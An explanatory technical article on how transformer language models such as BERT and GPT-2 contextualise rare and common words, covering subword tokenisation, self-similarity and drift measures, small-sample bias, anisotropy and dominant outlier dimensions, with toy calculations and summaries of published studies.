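# How transformer language models contextualise rare words

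## Words, tokens and layers in a language model

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the words that could fill a given place in a text. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) for machine translation. A transformer represents each word, or piece of a word, as a vector, which is a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. The vector starts out the same wherever the word appears. A stack of layers then changes it using the surrounding text, so that *bank* ends up with different numbers in a sentence about rivers than in one about loans.

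Researchers call this rewriting contextualisation, and its extent seems to depend on how common a word is. The vectors of rare words, meaning words that occur only a few times in the training text, tend to differ less from sentence to sentence than the vectors of common words. The reason is less clear, as is whether rare words also stay closer to their starting vectors. Much of the evidence comes from BERT, which Google released in 2018, and GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Both are very small by present standards, but anyone can inspect their vectors at each layer.

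### Splitting the text

Before a transformer processes the sentence *The dog sniffed the axolotl*, a separate program called a tokeniser splits it into tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. *Dog* almost certainly has its own entry, but *axolotl* may well not, and might be split into the three subwords *ax*, *olot* and *l*. The exact splits vary between tokenisers. Each entry in the vocabulary is a token type, and each appearance of it in a text is an occurrence, so *dog* appearing once in each of a thousand sentences is one type with a thousand occurrences.

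Frequency counts determine the vocabulary. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, adapted a method from data compression. The program starts with single characters. It finds the pair of neighbouring symbols that occurs most often in the training text, merges it into a new symbol, and repeats these two steps tens of thousands of times. Their toy dictionary contains *low*, *lowest*, *newer* and *wider*, and four merges produce symbols including *low* and a word-final *er*. The tokeniser can then spell *lower*, which was not in the dictionary, as *low* plus *er*. Common words get merged into a single symbol, but the merging usually stops before a rare word is complete.

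There are a great many rare words. Zipf's law, after the linguist George Kingsley Zipf, relates how often a word occurs to its rank in a list ordered from the commonest word down. Lestrade (2017), in *Unzipping Zipf's law*, gives it as frequency = C / rank, where C is a constant for the text in question. If the law held exactly, rank times count would be the same for every word. A Pomona College lecture gives these counts for *Tom Sawyer*:

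| Word | Rank | Count | Rank × count |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 1 | 3,332 | 3,332 |
| he | 10 | 877 | 8,770 |
| two | 100 | 104 | 10,400 |
| friends | 800 | 10 | 8,000 |
| sins | 3,000 | 2 | 6,000 |
| Applausive | 8,000 | 1 | 8,000 |

The product of rank and frequency varies widely at the top of the list and is steadier below it. Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral (2016), in *Large-Scale Analysis of Zipf's Law in English Texts*, tested three versions of the law on more than 30,000 books, and the version they single out fitted a little over 40% of them. The law is therefore only approximate, but it is enough here that a handful of words supply most of the text and thousands of others appear once or twice.

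Word frequencies in the training text for language models follow the same pattern. *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (Kim, 2025) examined two web collections in which the 2,500 most common words make up about three quarters of the text. A vocabulary of 24,000 entries already gives more than 95% of those words their own token, so expanding it to 196,000 entries mostly adds rare tokens. As the vocabulary grew, the average loss on the 20,000 rarest words (the penalty for giving the correct word a low probability) rose from about 11.2 to 13.4. A rare word with its own token has a vector that few training examples have shaped, whereas a rare word split into pieces can benefit from training on every other word that contains those pieces.

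Word frequency correlates strongly, but not perfectly, with whether a word has a single token. In *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2021) measured the rank correlation between how often each of 3,757 American first names occurs in training text and whether it has a single token. The correlation ranged from .630 to .835 across four models, where 1 would mean that the two orderings agree completely. Whether a name is split also varies with gender. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (2026) covers 12 tokenisers and finds that 49.8% of the more frequent male names have a single token in at least one of them, compared with 25.7% of the female names. After adjusting for frequency and length, male names still have 3.36 times the odds. Comparing rare words with common ones therefore partly means comparing split words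 with whole ones, so a careful study has to separate the effects of frequency and splitting.

### Through the layers

The transformer first looks up each token's vector in a large table. This vector is the token's input embedding, or context-free form, and training sets its values along with the network's other weights. At this stage *dog* has the same vector in every sentence. *Axolotl* is split into the tokens *ax*, *olot* and *l*, so it has a vector for each of these but none for the whole word.

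The model also needs information about the order of the words. Vaswani and colleagues add a second vector to each embedding that depends only on the token's position, and BERT and GPT-2 do much the same. In these models, the vector entering the first layer differs a little between *dog* as the second token and *dog* as the seventh. Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta, applies position information later, inside the attention step. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) notes that only the token embedding enters Llama 2's first layer.

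Each layer then does two things. The first is attention, which moves information between positions. For every token, the layer computes three shorter vectors, called the query, key and value. To update *dog*, it takes the dot product of *dog*'s query with the key of each token that *dog* can draw on, divides by the square root of the number of entries in each vector, and uses the softmax function to convert the results into weights that add up to 1. Suppose there are two such tokens, the vectors have 64 entries, and the dot products are 16 and 0. Dividing by 8 gives 2 and 0, which softmax converts to weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. The update for *dog* is the sum of the two tokens' value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. Each layer runs several of these calculations, called heads, in parallel. The original design had eight.

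After attention, the layer applies a feed-forward network, a small two-step calculation, to each position separately. The network processes the information that attention has just brought to that position, but moves none between positions.

Each step computes an update and adds it to the existing vector. Notes from Columbia University write the result as a running sum that begins with the embedding. (The original transformer also rescales the total after each addition, but many later models rescale only the input to each step and leave the sum unchanged.) A deep layer's vector for *dog* is then the input embedding of *dog* plus everything that the layers below have added. The embedding enters this sum only once, at the bottom. *TIDE* (Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a weakness and proposes feeding the token's identity in again at every layer. The arithmetic does not fix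 the size of the updates relative to the embedding, so they can be small corrections or far outweigh it.

When a word is split, the early layers also have to combine its pieces, because none of the three pieces of *axolotl* contains its meaning. This usually happens at the last piece. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) reports that the vector there can mostly be decoded as the whole word after three to five layers, but that for 23% of multi-token words it never can. Busigin and Pinter traced the process by artificially splitting single-token words and comparing the results with the intact words. In Llama 2, attention in an early layer carries a weak signal from the first piece to the last, and the feed-forward network combines it with the last piece's own embedding. The result depends on where the word is split. *Ad* plus *vanced* leads to almost the same predictions as the whole word *advanced*,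 but after *advance* plus *d* the model predicts continuations such as *raft*, apparently treating the *d* as the start of a new word. All these words were common enough to have their own token, so words that are always split may well behave differently.

After the last layer, the model scores every vocabulary entry by comparing the final vector with that entry's output vector, then converts the scores into probabilities, again with softmax.

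### What the top layer has to represent

The training task determines which token those probabilities are for. An autoregressive model such as GPT-2 or Llama learns to predict the next token from the ones before it. Its attention step blocks out all later positions, so in the example sentence the vector at *dog* can use information only from *The* and *dog* itself. The top vector at *dog* is used to predict *sniffed*. A masked language model such as BERT uses the whole sentence. Developers pick 15% of the tokens, replace most of them with a blank marker and some with random tokens, and train the model to predict the originals. If *dog* is one of the tokens picked, the top vector at its position is used to predict *dog*.

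*The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2019) tested what difference the training task makes by training the same architecture on the same text with each task. It estimated how much information a token's vector at each layer carries about the input token. In the autoregressive model, that information falls from layer to layer. In the masked model, it falls at first and then recovers in the top two layers, as the network rebuilds the token's identity. The estimate covers only the 1,000 most frequent subwords, so it is evidence about the training tasks and not about rare words. It still calls for caution in measuring how far a word's vector has moved from its starting point, because part of the movement at the top of GPT-2 comes from predicting the next word and would happen however well or badly the model had processed the current one.

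### Variation across contexts and distance from the start

As a word's vector passes through the model's layers, it may come to differ from one sentence to another, and it may also move far from its input embedding. These two changes are easy to confuse.

The usual measure of variation is self-similarity, the average cosine similarity between a word's vectors in different contexts at one layer. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for two at right angles and −1 for opposites. High self-similarity means that context makes little difference. The measure needs correcting in real models because even unrelated words can have vectors that point in similar directions, an effect called anisotropy. A vector's drift is the distance it has moved from its input embedding, or from one layer to the next.

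A toy example with two-dimensional vectors shows that self-similarity and drift are only loosely connected. In it, a word's input embedding is (10, 0), and some layer turns it into one vector in context A and another in context B.

| What happens to the word | Vector in A | Vector in B | Cosine between A and B | Cosine with input embedding (A; B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays near its start, similar in both | (10, 2) | (10, 4) | 0.98 | 0.98; 0.93 |
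| Moves far, similar in both | (2, 10) | (4, 10) | 0.98 | 0.20; 0.37 |
| Moves far, different in each | (2, 10) | (2, −10) | −0.92 | 0.20; 0.20 |
| Stays fairly near, different in each | (10, 7) | (10, −7) | 0.34 | 0.82; 0.82 |

A word whose vector moves far from its context-free form, but ends up in nearly the same place in two sentences, can have the same self-similarity as a word whose vector hardly moves. So high self-similarity does not show that a word has kept its context-free form. The last piece of *axolotl*, for example, is just *l*. If the early layers combine the word's pieces, the vector for that *l* must change a lot to represent a salamander, and it could change in much the same way in every sentence.

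A word's vectors can vary across contexts while staying fairly close to its input embedding, but only up to a point, because vectors that are all close to the same vector cannot be very far from each other. If a word's vectors in many contexts all have a cosine of *c* with the input embedding, their average cosine with one another cannot fall much below *c*², which is about 0.67 for *c* = 0.82. With only two contexts it can go lower, as in the table. Low drift therefore sets a minimum for self-similarity, but a word with high self-similarity can still drift any distance from its input embedding.

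Wolfe and Caliskan use this difference to distinguish underfitting from overfitting. If a name's vector barely changes with context and stays near its input embedding, they infer that the model has underfitted the name and is using a general-purpose vector. If the vector barely changes with context but has moved far from its input embedding, they infer that the model has overfitted the name to the few contexts it appeared in during training. Self-similarity is high in both cases, so their interpretation depends on the drift measurement.

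The evidence is more consistent on self-similarity than on drift. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, found that very common words such as *the*, *of* and *to* vary more across contexts than almost any others in BERT, GPT-2 and an older non-transformer model. Wolfe and Caliskan found that rarer names have higher self-similarity in all four of their models, at every layer they report. Their corrected results show no significant correlation between drift and frequency. They originally reported that rare names end up less similar to their initial representations than common names do, but Wolfe (2022), in *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41*, disclosed that the code had passed a transposed matrix to the similarity measure. Voita and colleagues found a link between frequency and change from one layer to the next, but its direction depends on the training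 task. Frequent tokens change more in the translation and autoregressive models, while in the masked model, rebuilding token identity seems to require larger changes for rare tokens.

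## How contextualisation is measured and how anisotropy distorts it

Ethayarajh calculates self-similarity over every pair of different sentences that contain a word, so five sentences make ten pairs. If the word's vectors at one layer are x₁ to xₙ, the score is

S = average of cos(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs with i ≠ j.

The sentences came from the SemEval similarity tasks of 2012 to 2016, which reuse many of the same words. Ethayarajh left out any word with fewer than five contexts, so the rarest words in the collection have no score.

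Ethayarajh's second measure, intra-sentence similarity, is the average cosine between each word's vector in a sentence and the mean of all the vectors in that sentence. It helps to interpret a low self-similarity. If a word's vectors vary a lot from sentence to sentence, and the words within each sentence have similar vectors, the layer may simply be moving all the vectors in a sentence towards one point. Ethayarajh found this pattern in ELMo, the older non-transformer model in the comparison. In BERT, the words of a sentence mostly grew less alike in higher layers, though they stayed more alike than random words. In GPT-2, they were no more alike than random words.

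The third measure, maximum explainable variance, estimates how well one fixed vector could stand in for all of a word's contextualised vectors. Stack the vectors as the rows of a matrix and compute its singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, from the largest down. Then

MEV = σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …),

which is the share of the vectors' total squared length that lies along the single best direction. Ethayarajh reports an average below 5% in every layer of all three models. That figure is easy to misread, because it is what remains after subtracting the same share for a random assortment of words. A word's best direction accounts for less than five percentage points more than the best direction for random words, and the unadjusted share can be much larger.

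### Mean vectors and small samples

Comparing every pair is slow for common words, since 10,000 occurrences make about 50 million pairs. The mean vector gives the same answer with far less work. Scale each vector to length 1, so that dot products are cosines, and let r be the length of their mean. The squared length of their sum is n²r², and it equals the total of all n² dot products. Of these, n pair a vector with itself and equal 1. The other n(n − 1) average to S. Therefore

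n²r² = n + n(n − 1)S, which gives S = (nr² − 1) / (n − 1).

Some researchers use r itself as the measure of how concentrated a word's vectors are. Ehara (2026), in *Accurate and Efficient Statistical Testing for Word Semantic Breadth*, does so under its statistical name, the mean resultant length. For a word with thousands of occurrences the choice hardly matters, because r² and S are then almost equal. For a rare word it matters a great deal. Rearranging the formula gives r² = S + (1 − S)/n, and the second term is large when n is small. Here is r² for words that all have a self-similarity of 0.40:

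| Sampled occurrences | r² |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 0.41 |
| 1,000 | 0.40 |

A word that appears twice in the sample looks far more stable than one that appears a thousand times, even if the model contextualises both to the same degree. Rare words usually have fewer sampled occurrences, so this bias mimics the effect researchers are looking for, which is weaker contextualisation of rare words.

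The pairwise average avoids this bias. Adding sentences adds more pairs of the same kind, so the expected score is the same for five sentences as for five thousand, although five give a noisier estimate. An unrepresentative sample can still distort the score. For example, five occurrences of *axolotl* from one encyclopaedia article will probably have similar vectors because the sentences are similar. The other remedy for the bias, which Ehara describes as typical practice, is to subsample both words to the same number of occurrences, so that it affects them equally.

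Ehara also finds that a simple permutation test can report that one word's vectors are more spread out than another's when the two are equally spread out. The test pools the two words' vectors, shuffles the labels many times, and checks how often the shuffled groups differ in spread as much as the real ones. But two words usually have different average directions, and every shuffled group mixes both. The shuffled groups are therefore more spread out than either word's vectors, which makes them a poor standard of comparison. Ehara reflects one word's vectors before testing so that the two average directions coincide, which leaves the distances within each word unchanged. This reduced false positives by 32.5%.

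Ethayarajh's other two measures share the small-sample bias. For vectors of equal length, intra-sentence similarity equals the r of the sentence's vectors. If random words have an average cosine of 0.40, and the words in a ten-word sentence are no more alike, the sentence still scores 0.68. Subtracting 0.40 then leaves an apparent surplus of 0.28. Some of the extra similarity that Ethayarajh found within BERT's sentences therefore probably comes from the formula. MEV can never be lower than 1/n, so a word with only five contexts scores at least 0.20 before any adjustment.

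Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance*, keep the vectors at their original lengths. For each token type they compute Q, the average squared length of its vectors; M, the squared length of their mean; and V, the average squared distance from that mean. The textbook formula for variance then gives

Q = M + V.

Their example compares *once* and *winked* in the sixth layer of BERT:

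| Token | Q | M | V | M/Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *once* | 494.1 | 239.9 | 254.2 | 0.49 |
| *winked* | 485.6 | 404.5 | 81.1 | 0.83 |

The vectors of *once* and *winked* are about equally long, but those of *winked* point in much more similar directions. If all of a token's vectors had the same length, M/Q would equal r², so for tokens with many occurrences these ratios are close to the uncorrected self-similarity. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira attribute the difference between the two tokens to *once* being a function word with little meaning of its own. Across BERT's vocabulary, V also rises with frequency.

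V has the same weakness as r². A token that occurs only once in the sample has V = 0, the value that Yamagiwa and Shimodaira's algorithm assigns at a token's first occurrence. V averages half of its long-run value with two occurrences and 90% with ten. Their regressions use only tokens with 10 to 100,000 occurrences in a sample of about 739,000 sentences, so the shortfall there is at most 10%. Multiplying V by n/(n − 1) would remove it.

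V can also be misleading when vectors differ in length. BERT and RoBERTa, a 2019 variant of BERT, rescale the vector at the end of each layer, so Q hardly varies between tokens in the middle layers. V then falls by almost exactly as much as M rises. In the larger RoBERTa model, the regression of V on M has a slope of −1.008 and an R² of 0.999, where 1 would be a perfect fit. GPT-2 does not rescale a layer's output this way, and even where the relation between V and M is strongest, the slope is only about −0.2 and the R² about 0.5. A GPT-2 token can therefore have a large V just because its vectors are long, so cosines or M/Q are safer for comparing words in that model.

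### Why unrelated words look alike

The same arithmetic works for all the vectors in a layer together, whatever word they belong to. M/Q is then roughly the average cosine between two random occurrences, which would be close to 0 if the vectors pointed evenly in all directions. But Ethayarajh found an average of about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 of GPT-2, rising to nearly 1 in the last layer. BERT is also anisotropic, and more so in its second-to-last layer than in its last. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) repeated the measurement on 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia and got somewhat lower values for GPT-2, between 0.46 and 0.61 in layers 2 to 8 and 0.885 in the last.

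The vectors form a cloud far from the origin, so they all point in roughly the same direction. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) measures this cloud in GPT-2 and in Gemma-2, a 2024 model family from Google. It averages each word's vectors, then takes the mean of those averages as the cloud's centre. In GPT-2, the centre's distance from the origin grows from 35 units to 379 from the lower layers to the higher ones. A word's typical distance from the centre is around 0.8 times the centre's distance from the origin in the early and middle layers, and 0.3 times in the last. If the words' deviations from the centre are unrelated to it and to one another, the cosine between two words' average vectors is about 1/(1 + 0.8²) = 0.61 in the first case and 1/(1 + 0.3²) = 0.92 in the second, which fits the measured cosines quite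 well. In Gemma-2, the ratio settles at 0.6 to 0.7 in the deeper layers, where the same formula would give cosines of about 0.67 to 0.74.

Other recent models are more extreme. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) reports random-pair cosines between 0.86 and 0.99 in multilingual models, at the layers where different languages share the most. *Lost in State Space* (2026) finds 0.9999 in the raw internal states of Mamba, a non-transformer language model. Small differences in cosine matter a lot this close to 1, because the angles between vectors are about ten times smaller at 0.9999 than at 0.99.

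A simple model shows what this does to self-similarity. Suppose that every vector is the sum of three parts at right angles to one another. The shared part is the same for all words, the word part is the same in all contexts of one word, and the context part is different and unrelated each time. Two vectors of the same word then agree on the shared part and the word part, so

self-similarity = (shared + word) / (shared + word + context),

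where each term is a squared length. Two vectors of different words agree only on the shared part. Let a rare word have a word part of 4 and a context part of 1, and a common word have 2 and 3. The table gives their self-similarity without a shared part and with a shared part of 95.

| | Shared part 0 | Shared part 95 | Shared part 95, minus the random-pair cosine of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word (4, 1) | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
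| Common word (2, 3) | 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.02 |

The difference in how the model contextualises the two words has not changed, but the gap between their scores has shrunk from 0.40 to 0.02. Anyone who saw only the raw scores of 0.99 and 0.97 would conclude that context hardly affects either word.

Yamagiwa and Shimodaira divide real layers in much the same way, splitting Q for a whole layer into the squared length of the overall mean (the shared part), the variance between the words' means (the word part) and the variance within words (the context part). Across six BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 models, the overall mean's share generally grows with depth. Of the remaining variance, a growing proportion is within words. Deeper layers therefore contextualise words more, but the shared part, which hides this contextualisation, also makes up more of Q.

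### Subtracting a baseline and subtracting a mean

Ethayarajh corrects for anisotropy by subtracting the average cosine between random words in the same layer from every word's score. This reduces the toy scores of 0.99 and 0.97 to 0.04 and 0.02, since random words already have a cosine of 0.95. But it also means that no adjusted self-similarity can exceed 1 minus the baseline, which is 0.115 in the last layer of GPT-2 if the baseline is Timkey and van Schijndel's 0.885. Ethayarajh concluded that GPT-2's last layer is almost maximally context-specific, but with a baseline close to 1, the adjusted score would have to be close to 0 or below it however stable the words were. Dividing the adjusted score by 1 minus the baseline would put layers on a common scale, and in the toy example it recovers 0.80 and 0.40.

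Neither step can change how words rank by self-similarity within a layer, because both apply the same numbers to every word. The rank correlation between self-similarity and frequency therefore does not change either, so a study that subtracts a baseline and still finds a correlation with frequency has not ruled out anisotropy as its source.

It could be the source if some words have a larger shared part than others. Suppose the shared, word-specific and context-specific parts have squared lengths of 95, 2 and 3 for word A, and 15, 4 and 1 for word B. Leaving the shared part aside, context changes A much more than B, but A has the higher raw self-similarity because its shared part is so large. Centring (subtracting the mean vector from every vector before computing the cosines) reverses the order, as does removing the shared direction.

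| | Raw self-similarity | After centring | Without the shared direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word A (95, 2, 3) | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.40 |
| Word B (15, 4, 1) | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.80 |

The centred figures assume that the two words count equally in the mean. Centring puts the words in the right order but leaves both scores too high, because it removes only the average amount of the shared part. Each word keeps its difference from that average, which then behaves like a word part.

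Centring also requires choosing which mean to subtract. An average over occurrences mostly reflects *the*, *of* and other frequent words, while an average over word types counts *axolotl* as much as *the*. *Attention Mean Fields* uses the average over types. This seems fairer for comparing rare and common words, because subtracting an average over occurrences would remove part of what is distinctive about common words but very little of what is distinctive about rare ones.

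### A few dominant dimensions

Timkey and van Schijndel found that, in the models they examined, the shared part was concentrated in very few of the vector's entries, or dimensions. The cosine of two vectors u and v is a sum with one term per dimension, uᵢvᵢ divided by the product of the vectors' lengths, so the researchers could calculate how much each dimension contributes to the average cosine between random tokens. The transformers in the table have 768 dimensions, while Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word a single fixed vector, has 300.

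| Model and layer | Average random cosine | Share from the top dimension | Share from the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 97.2% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 88.9% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 94.5% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Word2Vec | 0.130 | 3.1% | 7.7% |

In the last layer of XLNet, another transformer from 2019, one dimension averages 180, while the others average about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. The square of 180 is 32,400, and the squares of the other 767 entries add up to only about 460, so this one dimension almost entirely determines the vector's length.

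A large entry that was the same in every vector would raise all the cosines without changing which pairs are more similar than others. Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether this is the only effect by removing the top dimensions and measuring how well the remaining cosines predicted the original ones. After one dimension was removed, the remaining cosines explained only 2.8% of the variance in the originals in the last layer of XLNet and 4.6% in layer 11 of BERT. In the last layer of GPT-2, they explained 23.2% after three dimensions were removed. In these layers, therefore, using uncorrected cosines to compare how stable words are mostly compares their values in one to three dimensions.

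Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020), in *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, had already found such dimensions in BERT and RoBERTa. In 96.6% of BERT's vectors the smallest entry is at position 557, and in all of RoBERTa's the largest is at position 588. Setting these outliers to zero, which they call clipping, made both models close to isotropic. It also raised the baseline-adjusted self-similarity, which they averaged over 1,000 words that each appeared in at least ten sentences. In the toy example, removing the shared part likewise raises the rare word's adjusted score from 0.04 to 0.80. Clipping also helped slightly when they used the cosine between a word's two vectors to decide whether it had the same sense in two sentences. Accuracy rose from 67.5% to 68.4% for BERT and from 69.0% to 69.9% for RoBERTa.

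Timkey and van Schijndel then repeated Ethayarajh's analyses after removing the five most dominant dimensions from each layer. The average cosine between random words never exceeded 0.25 in any layer of their four models. Self-similarity was high in every layer, including the last layers of GPT-2, where a word had previously seemed no more similar to itself than to random words. Intra-sentence similarity now rose steadily with depth in all the models, so a few dimensions accounted for much of the contrast Ethayarajh drew between BERT and GPT-2. These results are averages over all words, so they don't show whether the gap between rare and common words changed.

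Standardising the vectors avoids having to decide how many dimensions to drop. It subtracts each dimension's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which gives every dimension the same influence. Timkey and van Schijndel compared it with three alternatives: subtracting the mean only (centring), subtracting the mean and removing the seven directions of greatest variance, and replacing the entries with their ranks. They tested each method against human similarity ratings for 4,577 word pairs. Standardising did best overall and improved on the raw vectors everywhere except in BERT's early layers. Centring helped in most models but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant dimensions vary greatly from token to token and centring leaves that variation in place. A centred self-similarity score from the last layer of GPT-2 may therefore look free of anisotropy and still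 depend mostly on one to three dimensions.

Timkey and van Schijndel found that these dimensions respond strongly to full stops and to the first position in the input, so they should not be treated as noise. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, pairs of tokens in first position have an average cosine above 0.99, against 0.623 for tokens elsewhere. A word that came first in all its test sentences would therefore look almost perfectly stable, whatever its frequency. Luo and colleagues also traced the outliers to position. When they trained RoBERTa from scratch without position information, the outliers did not appear, but the model also barely learned the task, which weakens this evidence. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 354.0 instead of 4.3.

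*Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) cites earlier findings that outlier dimensions correlate with token frequency and that, in the last layer, they push the model's predictions towards frequent tokens. The shared part may therefore differ between real words, as it does in the example of words A and B. If rare and common words have different values in the dominant dimensions, those dimensions could create a correlation between frequency and raw self-similarity, or hide one. Checking whether the correlation persists after clipping or standardising is a much stronger test than subtracting a baseline.

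### Whether transformers have to be anisotropic

One explanation for anisotropy is that training keeps pushing the vectors of rare tokens in a common direction. In *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) tested whether this could be the whole explanation by examining transformers for which this effect should matter much less. They included several language models that build their vectors from characters or bytes, and all of these were clearly anisotropic in at least one layer. Those that work purely with characters or bytes tended to be more anisotropic than the rest. Speech models were also anisotropic, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.2 in every layer. Most of the image models that use convolution, an older design without attention, were isotropic.

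Godey and colleagues looked for a cause in the architecture by passing random embeddings through a single untrained layer with BERT's design. The outputs were slightly more similar to one another than the inputs. When they added the same vector to all the inputs and increased its length, attention became sharper, putting more of its weight on a few tokens. They then followed a version of BERT through its training. As attention sharpened, the average query and the average key gradually lined up, pointing in the same direction in the first layers and in opposite directions in the last. They interpret these results to mean that training favours sharp attention, and that a common component in the queries and keys helps to produce it.

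The experiments are strong evidence that rare tokens are not the only cause of anisotropy, but they do not establish that it is inherent to self-attention. The effect of the untrained layer was small, and one of the image transformers that Godey and colleagues tested, MiT, was isotropic. Machina and Mercer (2024), in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, found that the larger models in Pythia, a family of language models EleutherAI released in 2023, also have isotropic embedding spaces. Mamba's cosine of 0.9999 shows that extreme anisotropy can also occur without self-attention.

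More recently, *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reviews evidence that outlier dimensions depend on how developers train a model, not only on its size. It cites a model with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, that lacks the usual outliers because its developers replaced the standard optimiser, Adam. A model without outliers could still be anisotropic if the anisotropy were spread more evenly across dimensions, but Timkey and van Schijndel found that most of it came from a few dimensions in the older models.

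Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, trained 108 small models, with 4 to 75 million parameters, while systematically varying the settings. They mainly studied the matrix of output vectors and measured how evenly it uses the available directions. Larger batches made this use more even, and weaker weight decay (a penalty on large weights) made it less even. Models with nearly the same loss could differ in evenness by a factor of two. The final-layer vectors, which are closer to what self-similarity measures, varied much less across settings. The study is therefore good evidence that training choices affect a model's geometry, but not that they determine how anisotropic its contextualised vectors are.

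Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, examined the training updates in ten models. For each model, they found the main directions in which its vectors varied early in training, then compared the gradient, which determines each update, along those directions and along an equal number of others. The gradient was usually much stronger along the main directions, often by a factor of ten or more in the first 30% of training, and the imbalance was generally smaller by the last 30%. On this account, training amplifies whichever directions are already prominent, and the resulting geometry persists. They also report that the input embeddings of frequent tokens vary less between training checkpoints than those of rare tokens. This does not contradict the findings on self-similarity, which compare a token's vectors across contexts, because input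 embeddings do not depend on context.

The evidence suggests that anisotropy is a common result of ordinary training, and that attention may encourage it but does not make it inevitable. It does not seem to make models worse. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods*, the two model families that transfer best between languages, Qwen3 and SmolLM3, are also the most anisotropic. But anisotropy does distort measurements, by amounts that vary greatly between models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports vector entries of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, against a maximum of 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. In the middle layers of models with such large entries, one or two directions account for 50% to 90% of the variance, while in models without them it takes hundreds of directions. In the input embeddings, *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026)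 finds about 60 times as much anisotropy in GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as in the next most anisotropic of six large models. In one model, a raw self-similarity of 0.9 could therefore mean that a word is very stable across contexts, while in another it could mean that the word is no more similar to itself than to any other word.

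## Measurements on ordinary text: common words vary more

The most direct way to compare rare and common words is to collect sentences containing each word, run them through a model and measure how much the word's vectors differ between sentences. Studies of ordinary text mostly find that common words vary more. This result is hard to interpret because people also use common words in more varied ways, so their vectors could vary more even if the model contextualised all words equally.

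Ethayarajh found that stopwords (very common function words such as *the* and *of*) have low self-similarity in every layer of ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. Ethayarajh calls this surprising because these words have few senses, and concludes from this that a word's vectors vary with the variety of its contexts rather than with its number of senses. If the models chose from a short list of senses for each word, a word with few senses would have only a few distinct vectors.

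This finding covers only the most common words, which differ from the rest in grammar as well as frequency, so it doesn't show that an uncommon noun varies less than a common one. It is also debatable whether stopwords have few senses. General dictionaries list many uses of *to* and *of*, while WordNet, the lexical database most researchers use to count senses, leaves out function words.

### How far apart a word's vectors lie

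Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) studied a much wider range of words in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*. For each of 39,621 words, they computed the word's BERT vector in ten Wikipedia sentences, then the radius of the smallest sphere that encloses all ten vectors. They estimated how often BERT had seen each word in training by counting it in Wikipedia and in BookCorpus, a large collection of books. The radius and the logarithm of this count have a correlation of 0.62. Every word has ten vectors, so the small-sample bias affects all words alike. *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2021), an earlier version of the work, reported a correlation of 0.63 for 500 words.

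An advantage of the radius over raw cosine similarity is that it is unaffected by any part that is identical in every vector, because subtracting the same vector from all ten points moves the sphere without changing its size. However, a dominant dimension whose value changes from one occurrence to the next can still account for much of the distance. Zhou and colleagues leave the effect of correcting for this to future work.

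Like other distances, the radius depends on how long the vectors are. This is a concern because, in a sample of 10,000 words, average vector length has a correlation of 0.68 with log frequency. That is higher than the correlation for any measure of spread that Zhou and colleagues tried, such as the average distance between two of a word's vectors (0.60).

The larger spheres of common words are not just a result of longer vectors, because cosines, which ignore length, show the same trend. Zhou and colleagues also used 2,710 pairs of sentences in which a word has the same sense both times. The cosine between the word's two vectors falls by about 0.01 each time its training frequency doubles, after adjusting for its number of senses, its part of speech and whether it has the same form in both sentences. A million occurrences is about ten doublings from 1,000, so the expected difference in cosine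 is about 0.1.

Yamagiwa and Shimodaira extended the comparison to RoBERTa and GPT-2 and to every layer. In all six of their models, V (the variance of a token's vectors) generally rises with frequency, while M (the squared length of their mean) falls. In the deeper layers of GPT-2, the vectors of common tokens also tend to be longer, which inflates V. But longer vectors alone would also raise M, and M falls, so the directions of common tokens' vectors must also vary more.

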